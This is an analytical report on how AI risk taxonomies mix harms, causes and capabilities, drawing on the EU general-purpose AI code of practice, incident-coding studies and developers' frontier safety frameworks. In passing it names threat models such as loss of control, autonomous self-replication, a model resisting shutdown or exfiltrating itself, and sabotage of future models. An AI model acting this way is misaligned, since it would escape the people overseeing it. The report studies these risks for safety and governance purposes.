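These entries mix different units. Large-scale discrimination is a harm, while loss of control is a situation that could lead to harm. Cyber offence, persuasion and automated research are activities, and CBRN refers to kinds of weapon.

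Several of the same topics also appear in the draft's list of sources, which includes cyber-offensive, CBRN and persuasion capabilities, and bias as a propensity. This overlap can be reasonable, since skill at hacking is different from a wave of cyberattacks. But the list of types doesn't always name the harm that could result. According to its description, automated research could speed up AI development, "potentially leading to unpredictable developments" of models with systemic risk. The worst result it mentions is another risky model, without specifying who would get hurt or how.

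The first draft also asked developers to sort dangerous capabilities, propensities and other sources into "tiers of severity". The AI Act's definition of risk uses severity to describe harm, so a developer would have had to assume a particular harm before ranking, say, the ability to self-replicate.

### The objection from Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, summarised the comments it had submitted on the first draft in *EU AI Act*, published on 12 December 2024. It objected that automated research "is not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and was at best a risk factor for other risks.

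"Risk factor" here means much the same as risk source, and the draft's description of automated research supports that reading. It is more debatable whether automated research is also a hazard, since "potential source of harm" is loose enough to cover a system that builds more dangerous systems, but in either case it is a different kind of entry from discrimination.

The unit of this entry was a small part of Hugging Face's larger complaint that the draft favoured remote dangers over the unintended harm companies cause when they deploy immature systems very widely. Hugging Face pointed to Recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, and compared these to the worldwide computer outage caused by a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. It also argued that loss of control lacked a clear definition or threat model, and that three of the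 six types relied on unstated assumptions about malicious users. The last point is partly about units too, because a heading like "persuasion" leaves out who would use the ability and why.

Hugging Face had an interest in the outcome, since it argued that the draft's priorities would be hard on small and open developers, who are among its users. That interest doesn't weaken the point about automated research, which anyone can check against the draft's wording. It matters more for Hugging Face's view that CBRN risks were remote, which depended on the evidence available in 2024.

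Hugging Face and the law firm Freshfields offered different explanations for where the six types came from. Hugging Face noted that large developers' own safety frameworks focused on the same topics, and suggested that this made agreement easier. Freshfields thought that international sources such as the G7's code of conduct had inspired the six types. Both may be right, in which case the drafters partly inherited their mixed list, as the AI Risk Repository did.

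### From "includes" to "may emerge from"

The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The second draft renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the original label because commenters had found it clearer.

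Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety chapter of the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

| Text | Named systemic risks | Where automated AI research appears |
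|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six | As a type of risk |
| Second draft | Five, without automated research | As a capability, and as something that loss of human oversight "includes" |
| Third draft | Four, without discrimination | As a capability, and as something that loss of control "includes" |
| Final text | The same four | As a capability, and as something that loss of control "may emerge from" |

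The second draft made the largest change. It clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", though developers should consider them when analysing risks, and that a model with the listed capabilities doesn't necessarily pose a systemic risk. It also dropped the word "dangerous" from the headings for capabilities and propensities.

Even so, the second and third drafts listed automated research both as part of a risk and as a capability. The final wording fixes this. Samwald and colleagues describe loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and they list self-replication, deception and autonomously creating or improving AI models among the sources from which it may emerge.

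It isn't clear whether Hugging Face's objection influenced the removal of automated research. The Commission received 354 survey submissions on the first draft, and when the drafters explained their changes to the taxonomy, they didn't mention the removal or credit anyone with suggesting it. They had separated types of risk from sources since the start, so they may have noticed the misplaced entry themselves.

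Discrimination was dropped from the list for a different reason. The European Commission's third draft says that some risks considered for the list were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. That may be sensible as law, but it removed the only entry that was plainly a harm, so the four remaining labels all refer to something earlier in the chain that leads to harm.

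The drafters also moved some sources of risk between categories. The first two drafts listed scalability as a capability and modalities (the kinds of data a model handles, such as text or images) under affordances and context. The third draft swapped them. It also added the ability to use tools to the capabilities, while earlier drafts had listed only access to tools, as an affordance. Drawing these boundaries evidently took some work, even though the drafters had already decided to keep the categories apart.

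### Appendix 1 of the final text

The final taxonomy is in Appendix 1, which has four parts.

- *Types of risk* are risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.
- *Nature* covers the three conditions from Article 3(65) and six further characteristics, such as how quickly a risk can materialise and whether anyone can reverse the damage.
- *Sources* comprise 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors, including the context in which people use the model.
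- *Specified systemic risks* are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

A developer that signs the code first lists the risks that its model might pose, starting from the five types. It then analyses their nature and sources to decide which are systemic. Whatever it finds, it must add the four specified risks, so it has to fit its own categories to those four. For each risk on the resulting list, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.

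This scheme sorts the list of autonomous replication, fraud, misuse and opacity into separate categories. It lists self-replication as a capability, and opacity, described as "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency", among the affordances and other factors. Misuse is in the same group as opacity, in an entry on the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. A separate entry covers inappropriate use, such as relying on a model for a task beyond its abilities. The student who trusts a chatbot for a medical dosage would fit there, since no malice is involved.

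The appendix has no entry for fraud. The European Commission's third draft had mentioned "large-scale fraud" under harmful manipulation, but Samwald and colleagues leave it out of the final description, which covers distorting the behaviour or beliefs of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A gang that phones 10,000 customers of one bank might not qualify. A developer could still identify fraud as a risk through the open-ended part of the process, because the examples under the five types include economic security. The omission also matters less than it would in a general catalog of harms, since the appendix covers only systemic risks.

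In the European Commission's first draft, the list on the nature of risks included who drives a risk (a state, a group, an individual, an AI agent or nobody identifiable) and whether it is intentional. These two items resemble the entity and intent questions in the AI Risk Repository's Causal Taxonomy, and they would have separated the bank fraud from an accident. Unfortunately, the second draft dropped both from its considerations about the nature of risks, and the final text doesn't restore them.

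### What stays mixed

The four specified risks are still different kinds of things. Loss of control is an outcome but not in itself a harm, because people could lose control of a model that then does nothing. Cyber offence and manipulation are things people or models do. CBRN is a group of hazardous materials and weapons, although its description refers to attacks and accidents. None of the four labels identifies what victims would lose.

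The other parts of the appendix have smaller inconsistencies. The examples under the five types include risks *of* major accidents, risks *to* critical infrastructure and risks *from* concentration of power, the same mixture that NIST acknowledges in its list. One of the 14 capabilities is the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". This describes a harm without naming the skill needed to cause it, so an evaluator wouldn't know what to test. For doubtful cases, Samwald and colleagues say readers should interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk.

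The code mixes risks and capabilities most consequentially in Measure 4.1, which covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. Capabilities aren't on the code's list of risks, but this measure uses them to gauge how large each risk is. For each specified risk, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities". Developers may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures, but they must include capabilities.

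Earlier drafts were more flexible. The European Commission's second draft let developers define tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the scale of use. One sample tier in the third draft was a model that "sabotages the development and use of future models", which is a behaviour rather than a capability. Under the final wording, a developer would presumably have to rewrite that tier in terms of the model's ability to sabotage. As the drafters moved capabilities out of the list of risks, they made them more important to the thresholds.

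The bank fraud shows that a risk can change while the capability tier stays the same. Suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where a model can imitate a particular person's voice well enough to fool most listeners. Better checks at the bank would cut the expected loss, but the model would stay in the same tier.

Measure 4.1 probably defines tiers by capabilities for the same reason that so many risk lists include them, which is that developers can measure them before release. The code requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts a model on the market, when the model has not yet harmed anyone. The drafters don't give this reason for Measure 4.1, but they gave a similar one for changing the rules on forecasting. Commenters had told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage "are harder to predict than capabilities", so the European Commission's third draft asks developers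 only to forecast when their models will reach certain capabilities.

The final text does require developers to connect capabilities back to harm. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm and justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. But an estimate can be as brief as "moderate", and each developer makes its own argument for the connection. Under the European Commission's second draft, tiers had to be on a "fixed and comparable scale" across developers where possible. The drafters removed that requirement from the third draft because it conflicted with letting developers define tiers differently.

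Manipulation is probably the hardest case for capability tiers. Hugging Face argued that manipulation depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate it meaningfully at the model level. That seems too strong, since an experiment can show whether a model changes volunteers' minds. Whether the model could change an election also depends on who uses it, how many voters they reach and what else those voters hear. Appendix 1 lists the number of users and the motivation of malicious actors as sources of risk, but a developer can define a valid tier for manipulation without considering either.

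## What errors follow when the entries of a mixed list are counted, ranked or matched?

A mixed list causes little trouble for an engineer who reads it entry by entry before a release. It can cause large errors when someone counts or compares the entries, for example by adding up their scores, ranking them, calculating what share concern fraud, or matching them with entries in another list.

### One fraud entered three times

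Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that a new model can imitate the voice of a company's finance director well enough to fool the staff, and that this ability can lead to only one harm. If the model can do this, the probability that a gang uses it against the company is 0.2. If a gang does, the probability that the company loses $50 million is 0.1. The probability of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.018, so the expected loss is $0.9 million.

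The company's risk manager keeps a register, a table that lists the probability and severity of each risk. The manager enters the ability, the misuse and the fraud as three risks, each with a severity of $50 million, the amount the company could lose.

| Row | Unit | Probability | Score at $50m severity | Expected loss once this has happened | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can clone the voice | Capability | 0.9 | $45m | $1m | $0.9m |
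| Gang uses it | Cause | 0.18 | $9m | $5m | $0.9m |
| Company loses the money | Harm | 0.018 | $0.9m | $50m | $0.9m |
| Total | | | $54.9m | | $2.7m |

The register's scores total $54.9 million, 61 times the true expected loss. The capability ranks first, with a score 50 times the fraud's, although nobody has lost anything at that point.

Part of the error comes from ratings that can't be compared. The capability row multiplies the probability that the model has the skill by the severity of a different event, the loss of the money. Once the model has the skill, the expected loss is only 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $1 million. If the manager corrects each severity in this way, all three rows come to $0.9 million and the false ranking disappears.

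The total is still three times too high because the same loss appears in every row. Better ratings can't fix this double counting, so the manager has to stop adding the rows together.

These errors can also distort spending. Suppose the company starts calling the director back before large transfers, which halves the last probability to 0.05. The true expected loss falls by $0.45 million, but the register's original total falls by less than 1%, from $54.9 million to $54.45 million. Halving the probability that the model has the skill would also reduce the true expected loss by $0.45 million, but it would cut the register's total by $27.45 million. A manager who trusted the register would pay 61 times as much for the second measure.

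A capability usually has more than one bad use, so it can deserve a higher rating than any single fraud it makes possible. But that rating should come from adding up the risk from each chain of events that starts with the capability. Those chains include the frauds, so giving the frauds their own rows in the same total would count them twice.

### Expert ratings of the 24 subdomains

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains, only about a third of which are harms. They used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgments over several rounds to find where experts agree and disagree.

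The question's wording avoids the manager's first mistake. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how likely each level was "to occur from" a given risk between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. An expert who followed this wording would rate the harm that dangerous capabilities lead to, rather than the capabilities themselves.

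But the question doesn't prevent double counting. Suppose terrorists use a model to design a pathogen that kills two million people. That harm comes from dangerous capabilities and from weapon development. It also comes from competitive dynamics if the developer rushed the release, and from governance failure if a regulator should have stopped the release. An expert could reasonably include the same pandemic in all four ratings.

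*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports as its main finding that experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, to 18 of the 24 risks. If each of those probabilities were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%, for independent risks, and 10% if all 18 ratings referred to the same catastrophe under different names. The ratings are compatible with both answers, so they don't justify adding or combining the probabilities as if the risks were separate.

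The study's ranking also mixes different kinds of entry. In Noetel's (2026) summary, the sources of the five most severe harms begin with dangerous capabilities, which are a capability, and competitive dynamics, which are a cause. Entries near the start of a causal chain can lead to many different harms, so we should expect them to rank high even if every expert answers carefully. The ranking may be a good guide to where governments should step in, but it doesn't reliably show whether, say, inequality is a smaller problem than dangerous capabilities, because some of the inequality may result from those capabilities.

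Averaging severity scores can mislead even when a list doesn't mix units. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers its five severity levels from 1 to 5 and averages them. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm, though the expected number of deaths could be very different. Mixing units may make this worse, since competitive dynamics could lead to no harm or to almost any harm, while the range for environmental harm is probably narrower.

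### Shares of entries are not shares of risk

The AI Risk Repository attributes 38% of its risks to humans and 42% to AI systems, with the rest unclear or due to both. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these figures to design interventions, such as training requirements for "the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions" (38% in their table) and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI.

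These are percentages of lines in documents. A danger counts forty times if forty authors mention it, and five times if one author splits it into five parts. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the Repository doesn't record likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. A regulator therefore can't tell from the 42% whether AI systems' actions account for most of the expected damage or hardly any of it.

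Mixed units add a further problem because the answer to "human or AI?" can depend on which link in the causal chain an author names, as it did for the patient who died of a wrong dose. In the invented register, a coder would probably attribute the voice cloning to AI and the other two rows to humans, so AI's share of the rows would be one third. If the manager splits the capability into imitating a voice, holding a conversation and choosing whom to call, AI's share rises to three fifths, even though the gang, the model and the expected loss haven't changed.

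Even a perfect count wouldn't justify using training to address the human share and standards to address the AI share. The company could prevent this fraud by training staff to call back, and the developer could prevent it by making the model refuse to copy a voice without consent. Either measure could work, whichever cause a coder has counted.

The figures for timing have a similar weakness. Slattery and colleagues place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it. Most harms to the public happen after deployment, while a cause such as mislabelled training data comes earlier, so a collection with more harms will tend to place more of its risks after deployment. Slattery and colleagues are more careful here, and say that the right balance would depend on evidence about how frequent and severe the risks are.

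### False gaps and false agreement

Slattery and colleagues also counted how many of the 24 subdomains each document covers. The average was 8, with a range from 1 to 20, and they conclude that existing taxonomies may leave "significant gaps" in risk assessment. Some of these gaps are real, or at least deliberate. Of the two documents that cover only one subdomain, one is about risks from interactions between AI systems and the other is about environmental harm. A company that used either as its only checklist would miss many other risks.

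But a list that includes only harms will score low even if it is complete. By the classification used earlier, only eight of the 24 subdomains are mainly harms. If coders matched strictly, a complete list of harms would score 8 of 24, which equals the average, and would appear to miss two thirds of the field.

The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues scored 13, partly because some of its entries describe acts or mention causes. It covers seven of the eight harm subdomains. It apparently misses the eighth, loss of privacy, only because of where the coder filed that entry. The list therefore scored 54% despite having hardly any gaps in the harms it set out to cover. The other large taxonomy of harms in the collection, by Renee Shelby and colleagues, scored 10.

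Capability lists score even lower because the Repository puts deception, persuasion, self-proliferation and several other abilities into one subdomain. Shevlane and colleagues' paper could have described twenty more abilities and might still have scored 2, so its score is a poor measure of how well it covers capabilities. A fairer measure would compare lists that use the same unit, for instance by the share of known harms that each list of harms includes.

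Matching two lists directly produces false gaps for the same reason. If one list has "financial loss" and the other has "voice cloning", a crosswalk (a table that matches the entries of two lists) may leave both unmatched, even if both authors were thinking of the invented company's fraud.

The opposite error is false agreement, where lists use the same word for different things. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) lists "coercion/manipulation" as a psychological harm that people suffer. In the Repository, "targeted manipulation" is something that people do to others with AI, and "persuasion and manipulation" is a dangerous capability. Someone matching entries by keyword would wrongly treat all three as equivalent.

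False agreement is probably the more dangerous of the two errors. A reader who sees an empty cell in a crosswalk may look for the missing entry, but is less likely to check a filled cell because it looks finished. A government could conclude that a company is tracking how many people its model manipulates, when the company has only tested whether the model is persuasive.

### Do developers and researchers neglect fraud?

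Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison between different kinds of list in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They examined whether the risks that developers and researchers write about resemble the harms that happen, and concluded that both groups pay too little attention to fraud and manipulation.

To get the developers' view, the team collected about 460,000 model cards, which are documents where developers describe their models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. Of these, 64,116 had a section on risks, but most of those sections contained only the default template. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest, and reduced them to 2,863 distinct risks for the catalog.

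The study used an earlier edition of the AI Risk Repository, with 967 risks, to represent the researchers' view. It used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, to represent real harms. It then compared how the entries from each source were spread over the Repository's seven domains, counting repeated mentions in the model cards.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
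|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The two remaining domains account for most of the mentions in the model cards. Discrimination and toxicity makes up 44% of developers' mentions and 27% of incidents. AI system safety, failures and limitations makes up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Within malicious use, the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation makes up 15% of all incidents.

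The columns count different things, because an incident is a single event and a risk in a research paper is a kind of event. A researcher needs to list fraud only once, however many people lose money to it. In the Repository's 2026 edition, fraud accounts for 5% of the risks but appears in 37% of the documents. The share of documents is the better measure of neglect, and it still means that most documents omit fraud.

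The "fraud" label also covers more than its name suggests. The Repository's definition of the subdomain includes cheating at school, blackmail and sexual images made to humiliate someone, so a newspaper report that pupils made fake nudes of a classmate fits there. If a developer warns that the same model can produce pornography, the warning describes an output and fits better under exposure to toxic content. This difference in units would make developers seem to have missed a risk they had mentioned.

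The gap between developers and incidents in malicious use is 18 percentage points. About two thirds of the developers' mentions concern bias, unequal performance or tasks that the model does badly, such as handling long texts, and these don't describe misuse. The entries that might be misuse described from the model's side are toxic content (12%), misinformation (10%) and safety entries that aren't about weak performance (about 2%). By a rough calculation, about three quarters of these would have to be misuse to close the gap. That seems too many, so at least part of the developers' neglect of misuse is probably real.

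In one example from Rao and colleagues, a developer had listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a text-to-video model. They note that this could lead to the frauds in the incident database, but object that the entry is too vague to help anyone prevent them. Both points are fair, because the entry names only a capability and the reader has to supply the criminal, the victim and the loss.

The gap between researchers and incidents is only 5 points, and the coding alone could explain much of it. Rao and colleagues kept the Repository's human coding for the researchers' risks but used GPT-4o to classify the mentions and incidents. When they tested GPT-4o on the Repository, it classified 32 of the 967 risks (about 3%) as malicious use when the human coders had put them elsewhere. Using GPT-4o for all three sources might have raised the researchers' share from 17% to as much as 20%, depending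 on how many risks it moved out of malicious use.

Several other things affect the comparison. Model cards are often copies of one another, so one developer's worries can count many times. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while many of the reported frauds involve fake video or sound. Journalists may also be more likely to report a striking deepfake than a dull software fault, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge media bias.

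Li and colleagues avoided part of the problem by recording harms and causes separately. For each of 499 incidents involving generative AI, they recorded up to two harms and any number of causes, which they called "failure modes". Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, impersonation or identity theft was a harm in 108, and financial loss was a harm in 52. A reader could therefore estimate the share of incidents involving fraud at 40%, 22% or 10%, depending on which category they used as a stand-in for fraud. All three percentages are correct, but the first is for a cause and the other two are for harms.

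Separate questions don't remove every overlap. The harms in the study add up to 802, since one incident can hurt people in two ways. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* also has counts that overlap across types of harm, and it warns readers about this. Readers double-count incidents only if they treat these totals as numbers of incidents.

### When the coder must pick one category

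GPT-4o matched the Repository's human coding for 83% of risks. Rao and colleagues found that many of the mismatches weren't clearly errors. One entry described an ideal system that people use for a purpose its creators hadn't intended. The human coders filed it under AI system safety, and GPT-4o filed it under malicious use. Another entry described how AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o chose misinformation and the humans chose discrimination. GPT-4o had been told to pick one domain "without overlap", so it had to leave out part of the answer.

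The team's later checks gave different error rates depending on what counted as a mistake. On a sample of 50 developers' risks, GPT-4o's labels matched people's own choices 84% of the time. When the team reviewed the labels in the finished catalog, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. Reviewers checking whether a label is acceptable will pass many that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. So when a list's categories overlap, a different coder could produce different results even if the error rate is low.

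The choice of list can matter more than the choice of coder. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks into a Google DeepMind taxonomy, which has no domain for failures of the model itself. Risks that didn't fit went under representation and toxicity. That domain's share came to over 62%, compared with 44% for the similar domain in the Repository's taxonomy. Many of its entries were about models that don't work well, so a reader who saw only the 62% figure would wrongly conclude that developers worry mostly about offensive or biased output.

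Studies of agreement between people usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) between two annotators using a taxonomy of AI failures that mixes mechanisms with consequences. Two of the 20 incidents they classified involved false legal advice or citations made up by a model. These incidents fit the hallucination class (false statements by a model) by mechanism and the legal liability class by consequence, and both annotators chose legal liability. If one annotator had classified those two by mechanism, kappa would have fallen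 to about 0.87. Their agreement shows that people can apply a mixed list consistently if they break ties in the same way. But 20 incidents are few, and the outside annotator had written related work, so unconnected annotators might agree less.

Agreement between coders may also depend on which unit they are coding. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 incidents involving children, recording the type of harm and the failure mode separately. Their agreement was acceptable for harms but only moderate for failure modes, probably because a news report usually describes what happened to the child, while the coder has to infer what went wrong inside or around the system. With a mixed list, coders have to make both kinds of judgment at once, so the overall agreement figure could hide weak agreement on one of them.

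Mixed units aren't the only reason that coders disagree or that an average can hide low agreement on some labels. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies how organisations respond to incidents, reports a kappa of 0.76 between two annotators across 32 labels, but only 0.17 for the label on conflicts of interest. People disagree even when the question is narrow. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), human raters decided whether reports matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, and their average kappa was 0.56.

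Some projects decide what belongs on the list before they count. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has two annotators classify each incident it takes from the AI Incident Database. According to the database, CSET counts an AI harm only if there is an affected entity, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Some incidents don't meet these criteria, so there are fewer AI harms than incidents.

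*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* applies a similar filter to a security list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks weaknesses in software. Three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 entries or marked them "out of scope". A biased hiring tool, for example, is out of scope because it harms people without being a security weakness in a language model. With this label, the models don't have to force such a case into the nearest entry, and it isn't counted as a gap in a list that was never meant to cover it.

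Automated coding reduces the work of classifying incidents but doesn't settle which category is right. The AI Incident Tracker uses a language model whose agreement with an expert consensus is comparable to the agreement between two experts, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Spot checks described by the AI Incident Database suggest that about 20% of the tool's severity ratings may differ from a person's by one or two points. A model can produce consistent counts by applying the same tie-breaking rule thousands of times, but a different rule could produce equally consistent counts with another category ranked first.

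None of these studies isolates the effect of mixing units. They differ in their incidents, coders, number of categories and rules about multiple labels, so comparing their kappas can't show how much the units matter. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same incidents to two groups of coders, one using a mixed list and the other using a list of harms of the same length with equally clear definitions. They could also have two groups of experts rate the entries on these lists, and check whether capabilities still rank first when each expert has to name the chain of events behind the score.

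## Can the threat models of different AI developers be compared through their risk lists?

Some AI companies' safety rules depend partly on comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable system with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and find no meaningful increase in overall risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider what other public models can do when it judges whether a release adds risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

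To apply these rules, a company has to judge whether another company's model is dangerous in the same way as its own. It can start with the list of risks in each company's framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve developers and puts capability thresholds first among the elements their policies share. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger protections. Readers could compare the lists line by line if every entry were a capability, but several of the main lists also use other units.

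### The units in four frameworks

| Developer | Main entries | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Capability |
| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Eight "catastrophic outcomes" in cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control | Harm, hazard or hazardous situation |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse (CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation); machine learning research and misalignment | Mainly cause at the top level; below it, capability partly defined by expected harm |
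| Anthropic | Two levels of chemical and biological weapons production; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Capability, in one case combined with affordance |

OpenAI's list is the most consistent. OpenAI defines each main entry, which it calls a Tracked Category, as a capability, and its table puts the capability, the associated risk of severe harm and the required safeguards in separate columns. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), it must be something people couldn't cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

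Meta works in the opposite direction, starting with the outcomes it wants to prevent. It then writes threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and identifies the capabilities each scenario would need. Meta argues that outcomes are "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model, which is a good reason to start with them.

Only some of Meta's eight outcomes are harms. Large-scale casualties or financial loss through fraud and scams is clearly a harm, but the proliferation of known chemical or biological weapons among people with limited skill is the spread of a hazard. The two outcomes under loss of control are losing the ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. A company could lose the ability to monitor a well-behaved model without anyone getting hurt. Meta explains that it can't foresee many of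 the harms in this area, but can identify the controls that would have to fail first. It assumes, in a footnote, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow such a failure.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but some of them describe more than a capability. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm measures risk rather than ability. One of the levels for AI research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development". That describes an event, so a model that nobody has used can't reach the level, however capable it is.

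Google DeepMind also has lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. A member of the research organisation GovAI points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the tracked and critical capability levels for CBRN differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and that the company doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

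Anthropic's column heading, "Capability or usage threshold", allows for more than one unit. Its entry on misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Access is an affordance, so Anthropic could cross this threshold by connecting an existing model to more of its own systems, without any new training.

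### One research assistant, four ratings

These differences in wording can change how companies rate the same model. Suppose a model does the work of a good mid-career research engineer, and every researcher at the company that built it uses it daily. But the company is short of computing power, so its models keep improving at the same pace as before.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model would reach the High threshold for self-improvement, which is defined as an effect equivalent to giving every researcher such an assistant. It wouldn't reach Google DeepMind's level for accelerating research, because that requires progress to be substantially faster than in the past. Since the model can already finish engineering tasks that take a professional two hours, Meta would go on to test whether it can do a senior engineer's research.

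Anthropic's threshold applies if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. The invented model meets neither condition. Anthropic addressed almost exactly this case in July 2026, when it clarified that the threshold doesn't apply if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

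In this example, the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's, so a reader comparing the companies' reports might wrongly conclude that the first company had the more dangerous model. OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much the model helps, while Google DeepMind's level and one of Anthropic's routes depend on how fast the whole field or company is progressing. The thresholds also have different purposes. OpenAI describes its High threshold as an early milestone for preparing stronger safeguards, while Anthropic's is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. Even if all four companies defined their thresholds as capabilities, they would probably still set them at different levels.

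### What happened to autonomous replication

Autonomous replication used to have a more prominent place in these frameworks. OpenAI tracked it as part of the Model Autonomy category until April 2025, when the company split that category into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

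OpenAI's reason was that the threat models for these two were "not yet sufficiently mature". Its definition of replication helps explain why. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". So a model that copied itself by breaking into other people's computers would fall under cybersecurity. This condition avoids the double counting that inflated the risk manager's register, but it leaves few cases that would count as replication, because it is hard to say how a model would kill thousands of people by replicating if it had no dangerous skill at hacking, weapons or AI research.

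Anthropic had downgraded replication earlier and for a somewhat different reason. Until October 2024, the ability to replicate triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic then made the threshold a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing and faster preparation but didn't automatically trigger the safeguards. It said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at the levels first considered required its stricter standard. In the July 2026 version, replication appears only in the change log. The closest current threshold, for misaligned AI, depends on access, autonomy and subterfuge and doesn't mention replication.

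The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, had a domain called autonomy, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. None of the capability levels in the April 2026 version is about replication. The closest reference is a remark that security measures also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", or copying its own files out of the company's control.

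Meta mentions replication as one way an AI system might acquire resources. It places this under "loss of ability to contain AI", on a list of emerging outcomes for which it considers current tests too immature. Meta treats replication as a step in a scenario, much as the EU's code of practice treats it as one of the sources of loss of control.

Someone searching the four documents for "replication" would thus find a research category, an entry in a change log, nothing at all, and part of a bullet point. OpenAI and Meta put replication where they did because they couldn't yet specify or measure the threat well enough. Only Anthropic judged how dangerous replication is, and it limited that judgment to the levels of ability it had first considered. The differences between the documents therefore don't show that the developers disagree about the danger.

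One objection to sorting threats by maturity is that the least understood dangers get the weakest rules, even though an immature threat model is no evidence that a threat is small. In OpenAI's table, for example, the only response listed for replication is to convert it to a Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy, however, OpenAI already requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model has also reached a High or Critical threshold in another category.

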